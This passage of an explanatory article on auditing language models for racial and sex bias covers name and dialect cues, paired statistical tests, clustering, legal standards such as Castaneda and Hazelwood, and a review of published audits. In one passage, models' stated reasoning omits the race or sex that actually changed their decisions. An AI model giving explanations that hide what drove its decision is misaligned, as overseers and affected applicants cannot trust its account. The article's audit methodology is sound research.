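An auditor who compared only Jake with DaQuan would report an 18-point racial gap. The racial gap within each column is 8 points, and the other 10 points come from a penalty that applies to both White and Black names. The 8-point gap supports a claim of disparate treatment. The 10-point penalty might still support a disparate-impact claim if more Black than White applicants have the penalized names.

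Salinas and colleagues argue that a name audit measures the effect of names, not race, and so bears on disparate impact but not on disparate treatment, though they note that some legal scholars disagree. Their position is reasonable for an audit that compares only Jake with DaQuan, but too strict for one that finds the same gap at each class level, because a factfinder could then reasonably infer that the model was responding to race.

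### Labels, dialect and affiliations

An explicit label such as "a Black woman" leaves little doubt about which race and sex the model inferred, and a gap between two labels is the most direct evidence that race or sex changed the answer. Finding no gap is less informative, because a developer may have trained the model to be careful when a prompt mentions race without changing how it responds to names. Salinas and colleagues avoided labels because GPT-4 often refused to answer when a prompt stated someone's race, or gave an answer that ignored the rest of the prompt.

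Models can also respond differently to a dialect than to an explicit racial label. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and in Standardized American English without mentioning anyone's race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, were more likely to convict them and to sentence them to death. Yet the models' descriptions were much more favorable when the researchers asked about Black people directly, so an audit that used only racial labels would have missed the bias against speakers of the dialect.

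Dialect is a realistic cue for a leasing chatbot, since renters write their own messages. But changing the dialect also changes the wording, so the base profile isn't constant. The landlord could then say the chatbot was reacting to informal grammar. The auditor can test this explanation by adding messages that are equally informal but in another dialect. Many Black renters don't write in African American English, so the result applies only to those who do. A complainant may also have trouble proving that her dialect alone revealed her race.

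A real résumé rarely reveals identity through a name alone. It may also contain indirect cues, such as membership in a society for Black engineers, so Keita and colleagues combined several cues when they made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés. They varied the name and title, the pronouns, a line about affiliations and languages, and descriptive words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. All five models estimated average salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions.

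Such a bundle is realistic, but an auditor can't tell which part of it caused the gap. An employer might legitimately prefer a "technical lead" to a "people manager." Keita and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment on 300 résumés, varying the descriptive words separately from the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest. Only the effect of the name, title and pronouns is clearly a response to sex. The researchers did not vary the affiliation line separately, so they can't attribute differences between racial groups to race alone. Some of the listed activities could also look like relevant experience.

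### Checks on the cue

An audit with one name per group can measure the difference between two names precisely but still reveal little about the groups. The auditor should use many first names and surnames and report the results for each. If the gap disappears when one name is removed, that name probably has an association the auditor overlooked. Salinas and colleagues checked for this and concluded that a few unusual names did not explain their results.

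Matching names on class can weaken the racial cue, because the Black names that suggest more education are also the ones people least often read as Black. Suppose a model penalizes every applicant it classifies as Black by 10 points. If it classified names as Black at the same rates as Gaddis's respondents, the measured gap would be about 9 points for the names that suggest the least education and 6 points for those that suggest the most. A smaller gap among class-matched names may therefore mean only that the cue is weaker. Adding a surname such as Washington or Jefferson strengthens it. The auditor can also state every applicant's education and income, although the Ivy League result suggests that this won't remove every assumption about class.

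Because the published ratings come from people, the auditor also needs evidence that the model recognizes the cue. Keita and colleagues showed 504 of their résumés to four models and asked them to identify the applicant's group. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions 48% of the time and the White versions 8%. Otherwise, they mostly answered that they could not tell. The finding of no penalty for Native American applicants would mean little if the model had missed the cue in half of the résumés. Sex can be hard to signal too. A Springer Nature post on name-recognition software, *What's in a Name?*, reports that such programs misgender Chinese, Vietnamese and Korean people more often than other people of Asian origin. An auditor who uses Chinese, Vietnamese or Korean names can add a title or pronouns.

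The auditor should ask about the applicant's identity in a separate session, so that the question can't influence the decision. The auditor should ask once with the option to decline and once requiring a best guess. In Abdullah X's study, four of the eight models always declined when they could, yet most of them still associated elite surnames with high status when required to answer. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a model missed the cue.

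Including applicants with no name also helps. In the same study, Qwen 3.7 Max scored candidates lower whenever a surname was included, by about 3 points for elite and common surnames and about 6 for rare ones. An auditor who compares a rare minority name with a common White name could mistake the larger penalty for rare surnames for racial bias, so the audit should include rare White names as a control.

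## How many pairs are needed and how to analyze them

Suppose an auditor has chosen the names carefully and sends a résumé screener 400 pairs of résumés. In each pair, one résumé has a White name and the other has a Black name. The screener passes or fails each résumé, with these results:

| | Black name passes | Black name fails |
|---|---|---|
| **White name passes** | 180 | 30 |
| **White name fails** | 14 | 176 |

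The screener passed 210 of the White names (52.5%) and 194 of the Black names (48.5%), a gap of four percentage points. Whether that gap is evidence of discrimination depends on how the auditor analyzes it.

### Three results from the same data

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the 44 discordant pairs. If the names made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favor either name, so about 22 should go each way. The test divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum:

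z = (30 − 14) / √(30 + 14) = 16 / 6.63 = 2.41

The result, *z*, is the number of standard deviations between the observed split and an even one. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 1.6% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.016). This is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

An analyst who ignores the pairing would compare 210 passes out of 400 with 194 out of 400, as if the two names had appeared on unrelated résumés. The difference would not be significant (*z* ≈ 1.13, *p* ≈ 0.26). The impact ratio is 194/210, or 0.92, above the four-fifths guideline of 0.80.

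The two tests give different results because they allow for different kinds of chance. An unpaired test has to allow for the possibility that one group happened to get better résumés. Here both names were on the same résumés, and both versions got the same result in 356 of the 400 pairs. Ross notes that matched testers in housing studies also usually get the same treatment, so fewer differences arise by chance. Without the pairing, the auditor would need about 1,820 résumés per group to get the same *z* from a four-point gap. McNemar's test is the right choice for these data because they are paired.

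The impact ratio measures the size of the gap but does not account for chance. It also depends on the pairs with the same result under both names, which McNemar's test does not use. If only 20 pairs had passed under both names and 336 had failed under both, the 44 discordant pairs would be unchanged and *z* would still be 2.41. But the screener would have passed 50 White names and 34 Black names, for a ratio of 0.68. An auditor should report the four counts in the table so that readers can calculate all of these measures.

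Pairing protects against differences in résumé quality only if both names appear on the same résumés. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) lost this protection in part of their study, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, when they reran some hiring prompts with reworded instructions. Their schedule for assigning names had put Black names on weaker applications, and the results showed an apparent penalty of 0.32 points for Black names on a five-point scale, far more than chance would explain. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the new wording changed the gap by only about 0.01 points.

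### When 400 pairs are worth 136

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. This is often false in a prompt audit because auditors reuse résumés, which is easier than writing new ones. Suppose the 400 pairs come from ten base profiles, each used in 40 pairs with different names. If Black names affect the screener's decisions more on one of these résumés, perhaps because it has a career gap, the 40 pairs built on it will tend to differ in the same direction.

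The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of pairs per profile and *r* is the correlation between the results of two pairs from the same profile. Even a correlation of 0.05 makes a large difference:

1. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + 39 × 0.05, or 2.95.
2. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, grows by a factor of 1.72.
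3. *z* falls from 2.41 to 1.40, and *p* rises from 0.016 to about 0.16.

The 400 pairs now provide only as much information as 136 independent ones. The reason is easier to see in the results for each résumé. The White name's net advantage on the ten résumés might be 8, 6, 4, 3, 2, 0, −1, −1, −2 and −3 pairs. These add up to the same 16, but half of the total comes from a single résumé, and four résumés favor the Black name. Few people would conclude from this list that the screener generally prefers White names.

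Reusing the ten profiles more often would not solve the problem, because with a correlation of 0.05 they can never carry more information than 200 independent pairs. A four-point gap would then give a *z* of at most 1.71. If the auditor instead spread the 400 pairs over 100 profiles, four on each, the same gap would give a *z* of 2.25 and a *p* of about 0.02.

The auditor doesn't know the correlation and has to estimate the uncertainty from the data, usually with a cluster bootstrap. The auditor repeatedly draws whole profiles at random from the audit, each with all of its pairs, and recalculates the gap each time. The spread of the results shows how much the gap depends on which profiles were used. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this method because treating repeated answers to one question as independent understates the standard error. With only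 ten profiles, however, even the bootstrap is unreliable, and the auditor should write more.

Miller recommended both paired analysis and clustering corrections in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), but many researchers still don't use them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. The uncorrected standard error in the résumé example is 42% too small, enough to make the result look significant.

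Results can cluster by name in the same way, which is another reason to use many names. Vohra and Ravikiran had 12 base profiles in each field and 40 full names, so their analysis allowed for variation in both. They also repeated it leaving out each name and each profile in turn, and no main result moved by more than 0.02 standard deviations. Still, they acknowledge that 12 profiles are few to generalize from, even with more than 40,000 requests.

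McNemar's test would be appropriate if these ten résumés were the only ones that mattered. It might also suit an audit of a leasing chatbot that receives the same ten questions over and over. In either case, the auditor could draw conclusions only about the ten items tested.

### Chance differences between runs

Some of the 44 discordant pairs may have nothing to do with race, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If the screener passes a particular résumé with probability *q*, two identical copies will get different results with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). That is 50% for a résumé that passes half the time and about 2% for one that passes 99% of the time.

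The auditor can measure this variation with placebo pairs, the software equivalent of the three-person tests in Baltimore and Miami. A pair of identical prompts measures how much the answers vary from run to run. A pair with two different White names also includes the effect of changing the name without changing the race. Suppose that 400 of these White-name pairs produce 28 discordant pairs, 14 in each direction. In the original audit, 14 pairs favored the Black name and 30 favored the White name. Chance could therefore account for 28 of the audit's 44 discordant pairs, and the remaining 16 make up the four-point gap.

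Placebo pairs can also reveal a faulty analysis. The auditor can randomly label the two White names in each placebo pair "Group A" and "Group B", then analyze the results exactly as in the real audit. If the auditor repeats this with many separate sets of placebo pairs, about 5% of the sets should show a significant gap. A much higher rate would mean that the standard errors are too small, perhaps because the analysis ignored clustering.

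Random variation can hide discrimination as well as imitate it. If a less consistent screener added 28 more discordant pairs in each direction, the split would be 58 to 42. The gap would still be four points, but *z* would fall to 1.6. The auditor can reduce this noise by sending each prompt several times and recording the share of passes. Recording the majority result instead would be a mistake, because it would turn pass rates of 55% and 45% into a pass and a fail.

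Many auditors set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. Vohra and Ravikiran did this but warn that "temperature 0 is not determinism," and two of the services they used added randomness they could not control. Zero may also differ from the setting the company uses.

### Searching through many comparisons

The *p*-value of 0.016 is valid only if the auditor planned this one comparison. Suppose the auditor compared four groups with a reference group in three kinds of job, using three question formats, for 36 comparisons. If the model treated all the groups alike and the comparisons were independent, there would still be an 84% chance of at least one significant result.

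Auditors commonly use one of two corrections. Holm's method limits the chance of making even one false finding, and with 36 comparisons it requires the smallest *p*-value to be below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of findings that are false. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/36, the next with 0.05 × 2/36, and so on. The largest *p*-value that falls below its threshold passes, along with every smaller one. A lone *p*-value of 0.016 would fail under either method. But if twelve of the 36 comparisons had *p*-values of 0.016, all twelve would pass Benjamini-Hochberg, because the twelfth threshold is about 0.017.

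Holm's method is appropriate when an accusation rests on a single comparison, and Benjamini-Hochberg when the auditor is looking for places to investigate further. Either correction must cover every comparison the auditor ran, including unreported ones. An auditor with a specific suspicion can avoid the need for a correction by naming one main comparison in advance.

### Gaps too small to find or too small to matter

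Before running an audit, the auditor should calculate the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect. By convention, this is the gap it would have an 80% chance of detecting. If about 11% of pairs are discordant, as in the example, the smallest detectable gap with 400 independent pairs is 4.6 points. An audit of that size would miss a true four-point gap about a third of the time.

This table shows how many pairs the auditor would need for an 80% chance of finding smaller gaps, assuming that 11% of pairs are discordant and the correlation within a profile is 0.05:

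| True gap | One pair per profile | Four pairs per profile | 40 pairs per profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 540 | 620 | 1,590 |
| 2 points | 2,160 | 2,480 | 6,370 |
| 1 point | 8,630 | 9,930 | 25,470 |

Halving the gap an audit is meant to detect quadruples the number of pairs it needs. Using each profile more times requires fewer profiles but more prompts. To detect a four-point gap, the auditor could use about 155 profiles four times each or 40 profiles 40 times each. The second plan may take less work if good profiles are hard to write.

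A prompt auditor can send 25,000 pairs in a day. With enough pairs and profiles, almost any gap becomes statistically significant. For example, with about 106,000 independent pairs, a gap of 0.2 points, or one extra rejection for every 500 Black applicants, would be significant. Statistical significance in a very large audit is therefore weak evidence that a gap is important. The auditor should report the size of the gap with a confidence interval, a range of plausible values. For the original 400 pairs, treated as independent, the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 7.2 points.

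A company that wants to show its screener is fair can't rely on a nonsignificant result, since a small enough audit will almost always produce one. When the analysis accounts for clustering, the four-point gap is not significant, but a true gap of eight points is still plausible.

The company needs an equivalence test, which can show that any gap is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. The usual method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval and check whether all of it lies within the margin. In the example, the interval for independent pairs is 1.3 to 6.7 points, so the company could claim equivalence with a margin of seven points but not with a margin of five. To have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under two points, it would need about 2,360 independent pairs even if the true gap were zero.

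Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring results show how the two kinds of test can fit together, since a gap can be distinguishable from zero and still be too small to matter by a standard set in advance. The models rated Black names 0.047 points higher than White names. The 95% interval, 0.002 to 0.092, barely excluded zero, and the result was not significant after correction for the 36 comparisons. But the gap was significantly smaller than the margin of 0.090 points, the size of the effect in an earlier study.

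The study's first 150 sets of ranked applications were too few to rule out a penalty of 0.067 rank positions, the margin for rankings. With 600 more sets, the study could rule out any penalty larger than 0.052. It could not do the same for lending or medical triage.

The margin largely determines the result, so a company should not be free to choose its own. Vohra and Ravikiran took theirs from published research, which made sense for testing whether an earlier finding held up. In a legal dispute, it would be better to base the margin on the number of people affected. A one-percentage-point gap in a screener that handles a million Black applicants could mean 10,000 extra rejections.

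Another check on a finding of no bias is a planted disparity. In the résumé example, the auditor could take a set of placebo pairs, label one name in each pair "Black," and change 16 of the passes under that label to fails. An analysis that works should report a gap of about four points. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of four sizes in their triage rankings:

| Planted disparity | Measured disparity | 95% interval |
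|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |

The method found the two larger disparities but couldn't distinguish the smaller two from zero. This check shows that the researchers would have detected severe bias in the triage rankings, but not the effect of about 0.07 they were looking for. Because the disparities were planted in the results, the check also tests only the analysis, not whether the model recognized the names.

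### What courts have made of the numbers

The most widely used legal benchmark comes from *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a Supreme Court case about grand juries in a Texas county. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the population, so random selection would be expected to produce about 688 Mexican Americans among the 870 people called for grand jury service. The actual number was 339, a shortfall of 29 standard deviations. In a footnote, the Court said that in large samples, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

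The same calculation works for the discordant pairs. The expected number favoring the White name is 22 out of 44, with a standard deviation of 3.3. The actual number, 30, is 2.41 standard deviations higher, the same as in McNemar's test. Whether the standard is two or three standard deviations matters here, because chance produces a gap of at least two about once in 22 tries, but a gap of at least three only about once in 370.

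Three months later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) showed how much the result can depend on the choice of comparison. A school district near St. Louis had hired 15 Black teachers out of 405 over two years. Black teachers made up 15.4% of teachers in the area if it included the city of St. Louis, but 5.7% if it didn't. At 15.4%, the expected number of Black teachers hired was 62, and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. At 5.7%, the expected number was 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to choose the right comparison, and added that its calculations did not mean that precise tests of significance were necessary.

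In dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens hesitated to infer discrimination from 15 hires instead of 23 without an expert's help. In a footnote, he wrote that one of his law clerks had since put the probability of such a disparity at about 5%. That figure appears to count only shortfalls. Counting equally large surpluses as well, as the two-standard-deviation rule does, would roughly double it. An auditor should therefore decide before seeing the results whether to count gaps in both directions.

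A paired test avoids the main dispute in *Hazelwood*, because an even split of the discordant pairs is the natural comparison. But the parties can still argue about clustering. If the 400 pairs came from ten résumés, the four-point gap is 1.40 standard deviations from zero, which is below the yardstick.

The Boston police raised a similar objection to the evidence about their drug test. *Jones v. City of Boston* (Kayatta, 2014) reports that over eight years, 55 of 4,222 tests of Black officers and cadets were positive, compared with 30 of 10,885 tests of White ones, a difference of 7.14 standard deviations. The department objected that the results were not independent because many of the same people took the test every year. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court, did not reject this argument in principle, but the department had supported it with only a vague, one-sentence footnote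 in an expert's report and had not raised it properly in the trial court. A company that objects that an audit's results are clustered should therefore have its expert recalculate them to account for the clustering.

The department also argued that the gap was too small to matter. The court agreed that large samples can make trivial differences significant, and gave the example of a coin that lands on tails in 50.1% of a million flips. But it held that plaintiffs don't have to show "practical significance" to make out a prima facie case of disparate impact. The court explained that statisticians have no accepted measure of it, and that judges would be left to apply a "know-it-when-you-see-it standard."

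Other courts have been more demanding. Maatman and Riley (2014) contrast the decision with the Tenth Circuit's position. The Second Circuit found no disparate impact in a 1991 case where the disparity was statistically significant but "of limited magnitude." In 1993, the Fifth Circuit called a difference of 4.5 percentage points trivial. The screener's four-point gap might therefore be enough for a court in Boston but not for one in Houston.

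The First Circuit's position is harder to defend for prompt audits. One of its reasons was that requiring statistical significance would keep many small disparities out of court, because proving them takes a large sample. That is true when the sample consists of an employer's real applicants or staff, but not when an auditor can create another 100,000 fictional applicants overnight. Courts that follow *Jones* may need to consider the size of a gap in a prompt audit more directly than the First Circuit wanted to.

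The argument for ignoring small gaps is weaker in a disparate-treatment case. If an employer rejects even one applicant because of race, that applicant has a claim. But an average gap can't show which applicant that was.

### From an average gap to a particular employer

Correspondence studies have the same limitation. They can show that employers as a group prefer White names without showing which employers do. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2021) developed a way to estimate the probability of discrimination at a particular job opening. Their main example is a study of 2,305 openings for recent college graduates, most of which received two applications with White names and two with Black names. The callback rate was 2.6 percentage points lower for Black names.

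Their method combines an employer's own responses with what the whole study reveals about employers. A simplified example with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose that 60 employers each call back two of four applicants:

1. If an employer ignores race, it will call back both White applicants one time in six, both Black applicants one time in six, and one of each the rest of the time. Sixty such employers would produce about 10 White-only results, 10 Black-only results and 40 mixed ones.
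2. The study instead finds 25 White-only results, 5 Black-only results and 30 mixed ones.
3. Because employers that ignore race produce Black-only results one time in six, 5 such results mean that at most 30 of the employers ignore race.
4. Those 30 would produce about 5 of the White-only results. At least 20 of the 25 White-only employers, or 80%, are therefore discriminating.

Using a full version of this calculation, Kline and Walters concluded that employers discriminated against Black applicants in at least 17% of the openings. Most employers discriminated little or not at all, but a few did so heavily. Of the openings where the employer called back both White applicants and neither Black applicant, at least 85% involved discrimination.

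The 85% figure depends on the statistical model. The researchers also fitted a simpler model, in which one group of employers discriminates to a similar degree and the rest ignore race. Under that model, the same pattern of callbacks gave a probability of 62%. Both figures would satisfy a "more likely than not" standard, but a regulator might hesitate to accuse an employer if the probability could be as low as 62%.

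Kline and Walters then used the simpler model to estimate how well a regulator could find individual offenders. With ten applications per opening, five from each group, the regulator could investigate only openings where the probability of discrimination was above 80%. Out of 1,000 openings, 170 would involve discrimination. The regulator would catch about 13 of these (7.5%) and wrongly investigate fewer than two of the other 830 (under 0.2%), so nearly nine in ten investigations would be justified.

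An ordinary significance test does worse. With only four applications per opening, a test at the 1% level corresponds to investigating an employer whenever the probability that it discriminates is above 33%. Most of the employers flagged would be innocent. The 1% is the share of innocent employers that the test flags, not the chance that a flagged employer is innocent.

*A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) applies similar methods to whole companies, giving each an estimate, an interval and a grade. The results show the risk of relying on evidence about other employers. One company's own data gave an estimate of −0.19, opposite in direction to the usual gap, with a standard error of 0.22. When the researchers combined this with other companies' results, the estimate became +0.10, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.22. This is a reasonable best guess about a company with little data of its own,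 but an unfair basis for accusing it.

### Accusing one company

A regulator that audits software can avoid much of this problem. An employer would notice hundreds of fictitious applications for one opening, but the regulator can send thousands to a screening program and judge the company by its own results. Information about other companies is then useful mainly for choosing which companies to test.

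The regulator still has to allow for the number of companies it tests. Suppose it audits 200 screeners, of which 20 are biased, and each audit has an 80% chance of detecting bias and a 5% chance of a false alarm. It will flag 16 biased screeners and 9 of the 180 fair ones, so 36% of its accusations would be wrong. If it first retests those 25 screeners with new names and profiles, it should confirm about 13 of the biased ones and, on average, less than one of the fair ones. Reusing the old profiles could reproduce the same false alarms.

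If 50 of the 200 companies use the same vendor's screening model with the same settings, a disparity in all 50 is essentially one finding about that model. The regulator should count it once when estimating how common bias is, even though it may affect applicants at all 50.

How much certainty the regulator needs depends on what it plans to do. Kline and Walters suggest investigating when the expected benefit is greater than the cost. A request for records burdens a company much less than a public charge does, so a first audit might justify the request, but the charge should wait for a second audit.

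Even a confirmed gap may be weak evidence that race explains a particular applicant's rejection. In the original 400 pairs, suppose the 14 pairs favoring the Black name are all due to chance and chance favored the White name equally often. Race would then explain 16 of the 30 pairs in which only the White name passed, or 53%. But the screener rejected 206 résumés under the Black name, and it also rejected most of those under the White name. The probability that race explains a randomly chosen rejection under the Black name would be 16/206, or about 8%.

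A regulator with access to the screener can do better by testing a rejected applicant's actual résumé. It can submit the résumé many times under her own name and under several White and Black names. If the résumé passes about 10% of the time under her name and the other Black names, but 75% of the time under the White names, the regulator has strong evidence that race affected her result, whatever the average gap across résumés.

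## What audits of language models have found and why they disagree

Published audits disagree about which applicants language models favor. Some found that models penalized Black or female applicants, and others found that models preferred them. Two large audits from the fall of 2026 found few or no differences by race or sex that remained after statistical correction. Most of the measured gaps are small, so changing the model, task or prompt can reverse them.

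### The audits of 2023 and 2024

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, asked Anthropic's Claude 2.0 for yes-or-no answers in 70 situations, such as approving a mortgage or granting parole. Each prompt stated the person's age, race and gender, and the researchers ran every combination, for a total of 9,450 prompts. Claude was more likely to say yes to women, non-binary people and people who were not White, and less likely to say yes to people over 60. The racial gap shrank but did not disappear when the prompts suggested race through names instead of stating it.

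Salinas and colleagues, who first posted their audit in 2024, found the opposite. They asked GPT-4 for numbers, such as how much to offer a named seller for a bicycle or what starting salary to offer a named applicant. They ran each combination of 42 prompts and 40 names 100 times, collecting 168,000 answers. GPT-4 generally gave the most favorable answers for names associated with White men and the least favorable for names associated with Black women. Five other models gave similar results.

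In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two sexes. They then had eight models score the applications from 1 to 5. The models scored women moderately higher than men, and generally scored Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White candidates. The pattern held for GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the prompt, removed the interview transcripts, or replaced the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

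### Older and newer models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* offers a simple explanation for the disagreement, which is that the models changed. Fourteen models decided which applicants to advance to a phone screen, using the same 24,024 Black–White pairs. Only OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo dated from 2023, and it said yes to White names 2.12 percentage points more often than to Black names. In the field experiment that the audit copied, Black names lowered the contact rate among human employers by 2.1 points, according to Keita and colleagues. (The audit itself uses a figure of 1.6 points, which adjusts for employer and occupation.)

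Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results would not remain significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The pattern for sex was similar, with GPT-3.5-turbo favoring men by 1.92 points and the later models either favoring women, by up to 5.80 points, or showing no gap. OpenAI's models favored White names in 2023, favored Black names by 0.61 points in 2024 (GPT-4o-mini), and showed no detectable gap in 2026 (GPT-5.4-mini).

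The researchers suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias first overshot and then improved. This is plausible, but a single 2023 model isn't enough to establish it. Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2.0, also from 2023, already favored people who were not White. Among Meta's models, the largest gap in favor of Black names came from a small model and the null result from a later, much larger one, so size could explain that change just as well as date.

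GPT-3.5 also gave different results in different audits:

| Audit | Task for GPT-3.5 | Result by race | Result by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas and colleagues | Give advice as a number | Worse for Black names | Worse for women |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Score teaching applications | Better for minority candidates | Better for women |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | Pick applicants for phone screens | Worse for Black names | Worse for women |
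| Keita and colleagues | Estimate salaries | Differences in 19 of 30 comparisons between groups | Worse for women |

OpenAI released more than one version of GPT-3.5, which may explain part of the disagreement, but the four audits also gave the model different tasks.

### What the model has to decide

Salary estimates seem to favor men even when interview decisions favor women. Keita and colleagues had five older-generation models estimate salaries while playing either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert trained in fairness. In all ten combinations of model and role, estimates for the male versions of the résumés averaged $756 to $2,715 a year higher. In a smaller experiment that kept the résumés' descriptive words the same, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate significantly for three of four models in the recruiter role, but for only one in the expert role.

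*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) reports that an earlier study by Nghiem and colleagues found a similar split within the same two models. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B favored women's names when choosing from a group of candidates, but suggested lower salaries for women when setting pay for one candidate at a time. The tasks differed in both the decision and the number of candidates, so either difference could explain the split. Still, an employer could not safely assume that a model that selects more women for interviews will also suggest equal pay for them.

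The largest penalties for Black applicants appear in mortgage lending. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took data from real loan applications and varied the applicant's race and credit score. Their main model, GPT-4 Turbo, recommended approval less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White applicants, by 8.5 percentage points at average credit scores and 13.3 points at low ones. On average, a Black applicant would have needed a credit score about 52 points higher to be approved as often. The model also recommended interest rates about 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. Eight models from several generations, made by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, showed similar patterns. These results are hard to reconcile with a general shift in favor of minorities after 2023.

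Clinicians have treated minority patients' pain less aggressively than White patients' pain. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* tested 17 models in 24 configurations for the same disparity. The models read descriptions of patients in pain, rated the pain from 0 to 10 and decided on treatment. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White male patient was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six were significant under a narrower correction within one configuration, and in all six the model rated a Black patient's pain higher or offered that patient an opioid more often. On the 50 clinician-written cases, no pain ratings differed by more than 0.17 points.

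The evidence on opioids is weaker. In nine of the 17 configurations that handled the clinicians' cases, the model offered the White male patient an opioid at least 95% of the time, so it had little room to treat him better than anyone else. Responses varied far more between models than between patients, and the share recommending a high dose for this patient ranged from 6% to 93% across models. A hospital's choice of model could therefore affect all its patients more than any racial gap the audit could detect.

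Even with one set of scores, which group appears to have the advantage can depend on the cutoff an employer chooses. When Gaebler and colleagues scored the teachers' original applications, Black and Hispanic applicants received the top score of 5 more often than White applicants. White applicants received at least a 4 more often, and nearly equal shares of each group received at least a 3. These estimates are imprecise.

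### Cues and context

Most auditors signal race with a label or a name, and the choice seems to affect the size of a gap more than its direction. Tamkin and colleagues found a larger racial gap with labels. Bowen and colleagues found that Black applicants did worse whether the prompt stated their race, gave a name, or listed a city with a large Black population. The pain audit's researchers expected names to reveal a bias that labels had hidden, but found none with either. The main exception is the bias against African American English described earlier, which racial labels did not reveal.

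More context can either remove a gap or create one. In the audit by Salinas and colleagues, most gaps disappeared when the prompt included a relevant number. In the mortgage applications, the gap remained even though they were full of relevant numbers. The difference may be that an estimate of a car's value nearly determines what to offer for it, while a credit score leaves room for judgment, especially with borderline applicants.

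Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that realistic detail can create a gap between groups of job applicants screened by models. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the models treated Black and White applicants almost alike. The researchers then added a real company's name, location and description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, one open model's gap grew from 2 to 11 percentage points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across the study, differences in interview rates reached 12 points and consistently favored Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

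The gap remained after the researchers removed passages praising diversity from Meta's description of its culture. It disappeared when the prompt asked the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding, but came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. None of the explanations mentioned race or sex, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the applicant's identity changed. An employer therefore can't rely on a model's explanations to detect this kind of bias.

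These results also suggest that an anti-bias instruction that works in a bare prompt may fail in a product. Bowen and colleagues told their main model to "use no bias," which eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. Tamkin and colleagues also reduced bias with instructions. But when Karvonen and Marks tried similar instructions, including one from Tamkin and colleagues, the instructions stopped working once the prompt described a real employer.

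### Rating and ranking

Lukk proposed another explanation: models favor minorities when they judge people one at a time but penalize some minorities when they compare people side by side. He gave 14 models 600 appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, and used names to signal race and sex. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5. They also ranked groups of appeals and divided $10,000 among them.

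When rating appeals, the models scored Black applicants 0.09 points higher than White ones, with smaller advantages for Hispanic and Asian applicants. When ranking them, the models placed Asian applicants 0.067 positions below White ones. They placed Hispanic applicants 0.044 positions below White ones, which was not quite statistically significant, and showed no detectable difference for Black applicants. All of these effects are tiny compared with that of why someone needed money. In a typical comparison, people whose hardship had an outside cause received $469 more than people whose own choices had caused it.

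The theory doesn't fit the earlier audits very well. By Lukk's own summary, four of them found only penalties for disadvantaged groups, and all four had models judge one person at a time. GPT-3.5-turbo also penalized Black applicants in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, where it never saw two applicants together.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3. The main experiment used 29,970 of these, and the rest went to follow-up checks and a rerun of Lukk's appeals. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in groups of four. In each field and format, the researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men, making 36 planned comparisons.

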